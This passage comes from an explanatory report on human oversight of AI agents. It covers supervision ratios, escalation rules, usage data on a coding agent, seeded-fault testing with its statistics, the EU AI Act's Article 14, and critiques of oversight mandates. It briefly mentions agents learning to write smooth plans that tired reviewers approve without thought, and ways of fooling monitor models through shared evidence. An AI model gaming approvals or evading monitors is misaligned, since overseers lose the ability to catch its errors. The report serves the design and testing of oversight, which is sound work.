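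Two supervisors can also share a queue. If each handles 28 requests an hour alone, requests take 30 minutes on average. If they share all 56, the average falls to about 16 minutes, because neither is idle while the other has a backlog. However, each will often get requests from an agent she hasn't been following. If catching up adds nine seconds to every request, they can no longer handle all 56 an hour.

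### Ratios in practice

Waymo reports having about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 robotaxis, or one person for every 43 vehicles. If a third of the vehicles were parked or charging, there would be about 29 active vehicles per person. Since these workers mostly give advice, the ratio is weak evidence of how many cars one person could drive remotely.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the cars get help in time. If each request took one minute and Waymo wanted each worker to be busy half the time, each of that worker's 43 cars could ask for help only once every 86 minutes on average. A city with frequent roadworks might need many more staff for the same number of cars.

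For software agents, the closest published measure is how much an agent does before a person steps in. Pan and colleagues found that 68% of 60 deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The survey ran from July to October 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks, so current agents may run longer. A step can also be anything from opening a file to deleting a database.

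Another measure is the share of work that people must review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. An agent might have to decide whether a patient's kidneys had failed within 48 hours of a scan and state its confidence. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But for the systems to qualify for use at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

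The most likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If each review took ten minutes, the difference would add up to 16 hours of staff time per 1,000 cases. An organisation that chose an agent by accuracy alone would miss this difference.

Both review shares look high for such a small improvement. Reviewers who never made mistakes could raise GPT-5.4's average to 76% by checking a random 12% of its cases. The review shares are probably larger than that at least partly because the result had to be statistically convincing on new cases.

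### Who decides when a person looks

An *escalation rule* determines which cases reach the supervisor. Someone or something has to apply it:

| Who decides | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The agent stops after ten steps, or before any permanent deletion | Takes no account of how doubtful the case is |
| The person | She interrupts when something looks wrong | She has to be watching, and to notice |
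| The agent | It asks when an instruction is unclear | It doesn't ask when it is confident and wrong |
| Another model | A monitor refers suspicious actions to her | It may miss the same errors as the agent |

Fixed rules work best when they bring the person in early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that the error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through, or around step nine of a 50-step run. A person who checked the work at step ten could catch the error with 40 steps left, if she recognised it.

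The same failed runs show why agents shouldn't be the only ones to decide. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 14 other runs, an agent expressed doubt, for example by writing "please verify", but this had no effect. An agent's doubts are useful only if they pause the work or reach a person.

These figures don't measure how often agents catch their errors, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. A language model did the analysis, and people had not yet systematically checked its judgements. It listed human review among the controls that could have caught the error in 31 of the 95 runs, but never as the most direct one.

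Another model can look at every action, and the classifier in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But a second model adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. Wang and colleagues cite a study of models that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the models used a source of evidence they shared.

In case studies by Pan and colleagues, teams that used a model to judge an agent's answers sent experts the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, nobody would check the wrong answers that the model had rated with high confidence.

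Someone still has to choose the confidence level below which a person reviews a case. Chatrath and colleagues run the agent on sample cases, then calculate what each possible rule would have cost and how reliable the results would have been. They choose the cheapest rule that meets the reliability target and test it, unchanged, on new cases. Without this test, a rule might look good only because it suited the cases used to choose it.

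### How users of a coding agent divide their attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code outside experiments. It measures the work in turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
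| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit this interpretation but don't show that oversight improves. A user who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing one, while a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore be corrections that users would previously have made by refusing an action. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and nobody knows how many errors new or experienced users missed.

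People often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. They interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users have similar reasons, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

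The agent also stops by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), or to clarify a vague request (13%). This suggests the agent has some ability to recognise when it needs help, though Anthropic notes that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

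Most turns are too short for a user to supervise many agents. The median turn was about 45 seconds, so a user who also needs 45 seconds to read the result and reply can supervise two agents at once (a fan-out of two). The 99.9th-percentile turn was much longer, rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026 before falling somewhat. Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

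Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. About 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals a day if it asked only before irreversible ones.

All these data come from one company, and its own model, Claude, judged the complexity of tasks, the reasons for stopping and whether a person was involved. Manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with human involvement are probably lower. For a later report on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic compared Claude's classifications with automatic records and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labelled as creating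 or modifying code. This suggests that Claude's simple labels are fairly reliable, but complexity and risk are harder to judge.

Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, although the evidence on approval prompts supports it. The usage study provides weaker support for relying on users to interrupt, because it doesn't measure whether they interrupt when they should.

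### Losing the skill to supervise

Experience with an agent may also make a person worse at checking its work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies to people who delegate work to agents. Experts gradually lose the ability to recognise mistakes, and beginners may never acquire it.

They also describe a feedback loop. Suppose a tired user approves any plan that reads smoothly, and the developer trains the next version of the agent on her approvals. The agent then learns to write smooth plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. This can happen unintentionally if the developer treats approval as a sign of good work.

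Skill matters, since advanced programmers fixed far more silent defects than beginners did. A programmer who lost much of her skill would probably miss many more. The evidence that using agents causes such a loss is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite accounts from developers who struggle to stay engaged and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call the essay study initial evidence, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone catches errors.

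Some evidence counts against this. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many silent defects programmers fixed, and Anthropic's experienced users interrupted more often than less experienced ones. But neither study tracked the same people's skill over time. A better test would measure how well supervisors find errors without help, then measure again after a year in which some delegated their work and others did not.

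Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise and follow over many steps. This is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to supervise, but it doesn't show that supervisors lose skill.

The second objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but point out that people need judgement to use them and rarely read every detail. The third objection is that better-aligned agents won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, and that training on human preferences can't reliably produce them if the people giving the ratings are no longer paying attention.

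Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between tasks, and compulsory breaks. A break can restore attention but not a skill that someone hasn't used for a year, so an organisation needs to know whether its staff are losing attention or skill. They also recommend that the person who approves an agent's work should not benefit from approving it.

Practice takes time away from supervision. Suppose ten supervisors have ten agents each and spend a tenth of their working hours doing the job themselves, so that one supervisor is always away from the queue. If the other nine share the absent supervisor's agents equally, each handles about 22 requests an hour instead of 20, and the average time to resolution rises from six minutes to just under eight. With 14 agents per supervisor, the other nine would receive 31 requests an hour each and could never catch up.

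## Testing whether the oversight works

If an agent is right 98% of the time, a supervisor who has lost her skill or attention can look just like one who hasn't, because both approve almost everything. To tell them apart, an organisation has to give them errors it already knows about and count how many they catch. A *seeded fault* is a harmless error planted for this purpose, like the dangerous command Anthropic showed its testers or the defects in the silent-defect study.

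### The procedure

1. State which harm the supervisor should prevent and how long she has. For the mail agent, the harm could be the permanent deletion of a message from a court, a bank or a landlord. She has 270 seconds if the server erases mail at once, and thirty days if it doesn't. The organisation should also decide in advance what miss rate it will accept.
2. Plant faults in her ordinary work, as rarely as real ones occur if possible. The software must make each fault harmless, for example by refusing to run a planted command whatever she answers. Someone else keeps a list of the faults, so that nobody mistakes a real error for a test.
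3. Record which faults she catches, how long she takes and how many correct actions she refuses. Do this both early and late in a shift. A fault that she catches after the time budget has run out counts as a miss.
4. Rehearse the stop without warning, on a copy of the system. Use the person who would be on duty and the device she would have with her, and count the actions that still run after her command. Ten successful rehearsals in a row are encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.
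5. Run the same cases through the system without her and compare the results.
6. Repeat the test after every change of model, tools or task, and from time to time even if nothing has changed.

Organisations are probably most tempted to skip the comparison in step 5. Suppose an agent working alone makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A supervisor corrects 30 of them but spoils 38 of the 950 correct results, leaving 58 errors. The work is now less accurate, even though she catches 60% of the agent's errors. She may still be worth having if the errors she catches cost more than the ones she introduces. If each of the agent's errors costs $1,000 and each result she spoils costs $50, she cuts the total cost of errors from $50,000 to $21,900.

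Step 6 matters because supervisors change as well as systems. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research on AI tools that give direct answers. People relied on these tools more over time, and this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors when the tool went wrong. A test in the first week of a deployment would miss this effect. Spatola argues that agencies should test whether people can detect failures after repeated exposure to a tool.

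### How many faults to plant

Suppose a supervisor catches 24 of 30 seeded faults, or 80%. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that are reasonably consistent with that result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faults she caught, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Faults caught (80% in each case) | 95% interval |
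|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Thirty faults are enough to show that she isn't catching 95% of errors, but not whether she catches two-thirds or nine-tenths.

Showing that misses are rare takes many more faults. If a supervisor's true miss rate were 1%, she would catch n faults in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 faults. An organisation that wants 95% confidence in a miss rate below 1% therefore needs about 300 faults without a miss, or 473 if it allows one. A supervisor who misses only 0.5% of faults meets that standard, but has just a 22% chance of catching all 299. Showing a miss rate below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 faults without a miss. Nobody will run that test, so an error that must never get through needs a technical barrier.

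Comparing the start and end of a shift also takes more faults than most people would expect. Suppose she catches 14 of 15 faults in the first half and 10 of 15 in the second. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in six even if her true detection rate had not changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 90% to 70%, the organisation needs about 62 faults in each half. For a fall from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200.

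Planting faults at a realistic rate makes testing slow. If a supervisor checks 200 actions a day and one action in 1,000 is really wrong, planting faults at the same rate gives her one every five working days. Collecting 30 would take about seven months, and collecting 300 would take six years. Ten supervisors tested together could collect 300 in 150 working days, but the result would describe the group, not any individual supervisor.

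Splitting test faults among only a few people gives less information than testing the same number independently, because a careless supervisor tends to miss many of hers. If each person receives m faults and the correlation between results from the same person is ρ, the organisation should divide the total number of faults by 1 + (m − 1)ρ to find the equivalent number of independent ones. With ten people, 30 faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 faults are equivalent to only about 77 independent ones.

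### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Airports have the same difficulty, because baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's baggage and then shows the screener whether she found it.

These images artificially raise officers' vigilance, as airports intend. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that when threats are rare, officers become less inclined to report one and so miss more. Planted threats counteract this by making threats seem more common. Officers at the airport they studied caught 88% of the planted images, but those officers saw such images regularly. A company that plants faults for a month and then stops could easily overestimate how well its supervisors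 will do afterwards.

The company can avoid this by continuing to plant faults indefinitely, so that supervisors always work under the conditions in which they are tested. It can also compare how many faults supervisors catch at two planting rates. If they catch 85% when one action in 50 is planted and 70% when one in 500 is, they probably catch 70% or fewer of real errors when those are rarer still.

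Planted faults may also look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport's images, and the ratings suggested that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario. A gun might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images of loose items in a tray but only 8% of those of a bag. If officers caught every flawed or unrealistic image, they would need to catch only 82% of the others to reach 88% overall. They might also learn to look for flaws instead of weapons.

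For an AI agent, the best source of planted faults is a record of its real mistakes. Before using them, the company can mix 20 planted faults with 20 real ones and ask experienced colleagues which are which. If they are right much more than half the time, the planted faults need to be more realistic. The company should also report results for each kind of fault separately, because an average depends heavily on which faults the tester chose, as it did in the silent-defect study. No set of planted faults can represent a kind of error that nobody has thought of.

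### What the records show

Many organisations already record how often supervisors refuse an action. With b for the base rate of errors, H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

refusal rate = b × H + (1 − b) × F

A supervisor's refusal rate alone can't determine how often the system's actions are wrong, what share of the wrong ones the supervisor catches, or what share of the correct ones the supervisor refuses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requested actions are wrong, and two supervisors each refuse 2% of the requests. One refuses exactly the 20 wrong actions. The other refuses every fiftieth request without reading any of them, and catches 0.4 errors on average.

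How often reviewers refuse a system's recommendations does not show whether their oversight works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes official guidance under which a decision counts as fully automated if the human reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often. This encourages reviewers to disagree even when the algorithm is right. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which inflated detention rates.

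Seeded faults make the rest of the record easier to interpret:

| Pattern | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Every approval takes a second or two | She isn't reading the requests | Fewer prompts, with questions she can't answer without looking |
| Detection and false alarms both fall during a shift | She has become reluctant to refuse | Feedback on the faults she missed |
| Detection falls but false alarms don't | She is tired | Shorter shifts |
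| She refuses many faults and many correct actions | She is suspicious but can't tell them apart | Better information about each action |
| She catches faults after the time budget | The alert or the command is too slow | A faster alert, or a delay before the action runs |
| She opens the evidence and then approves | She doesn't recognise the fault, or doesn't feel free to refuse | Asking her which |
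| She catches planted faults while real errors get through | The planted faults are too easy or of the wrong kind | New faults based on recent incidents |
| Actions continue after she presses stop | The command doesn't reach everything | Repairs to the control, then another rehearsal |

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. A personal mail agent would not normally count as high-risk. The table follows the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

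| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The design, including the interface, must let people oversee the system effectively while it is in use |
| 2 | Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in foreseeable misuse |
| 3 | The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The provider builds them in, specifies them for the organisation using the system, or does both |
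| 4(a) | Supervisors must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for anomalies |
| 4(b) | They must be able to remain aware of automation bias |
| 4(c) | They must be able to interpret the output correctly |
| 4(d) | They must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output |
| 4(e) | They must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar |
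| 5 | Before anyone acts on a remote biometric identification, such as a face match, at least two competent people must confirm it separately |

Clause 5 has an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law may treat a second check as disproportionate. The word "separately" matters because if each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and they work independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person sees the first one's answer, the figure could be close to 10%.

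Clause 4 requires the provider to supply a system that makes these things possible. Article 26, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article sets a detection rate or explicitly requires anyone to measure one. A company could train its staff about automation bias and give them a working stop button without ever learning that they miss most errors. Awareness is also a weak remedy, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the system. The word "effectively" in clause 1 could support a stricter reading, and testing with seeded faults would be a natural way to show that a system meets that stricter standard.

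None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 14 without changing its wording. The Act's high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. For machinery, including factory robots, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the separate machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

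EU airport rules, by contrast, measure the screeners' performance. At many airports, officers who fall below a minimum detection rate for planted images must retrain and pass a test before they screen baggage again. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons concentrates on the machine and requires realistic testing of the weapon. It also calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves each attack.

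### Green's case against oversight mandates

Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms, including laws and guidance documents, and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone rubber-stamp the decisions. Others rely on an official's discretion to override the algorithm, though people often override correct recommendations and follow wrong ones. The rest ask for "meaningful" oversight without defining it, and often call for explanations, which can make people trust wrong recommendations more.

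Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard makes a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as its score didn't determine the sentence. Green replies that the score has no purpose if it can't change any sentence, and needs to be good enough for sentencing if it can. He concludes that if the court doubted the program, it should have kept it out of sentencing.

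Oversight mandates can also shift blame to lower-level staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false face match, their chief said that the technology hadn't failed and blamed "a horrible investigation". He had also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators were careless, but they hadn't chosen to use the software.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they believed it held too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the tank they relied on instead stayed full.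 Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that early news coverage blamed them and paid much less attention to the people who had designed and run the plant.

Passi and Singh fear that users of AI agents will end up in the same position. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". A user who can't tell what the agent is doing has little control over it, but may still be blamed for what it does.

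Defenders of mandates reply that oversight isn't intended to work alone. AI governance specialists interviewed for *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, said it isn't meant to be a catch-all and depends on the supervisor's training and authority. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. People also sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Green acknowledges an evaluation that found child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes.

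Passi and Singh go further and argue that agents will always need human oversight, because some failures are a normal part of how agents work. They want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility. Green would also keep people involved, but he proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, then show through experiments that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test these claims with members of the public in a laboratory, then with practitioners. It would publish the results for democratic approval before using the system, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

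These replies justify keeping a supervisor but not assuming that she is effective, so Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, though few small organisations could afford his whole process. Tests can't settle every objection, because an unjust use of facial recognition would remain unjust even with a perfect supervisor. But they can show what an organisation knew when it relied on her. If its own records show that trained, rested supervisors catch only 40% of a certain kind of fault, a supervisor who misses a real fault of that kind has performed as expected, and the managers who relied on her should be held responsible for the miss.
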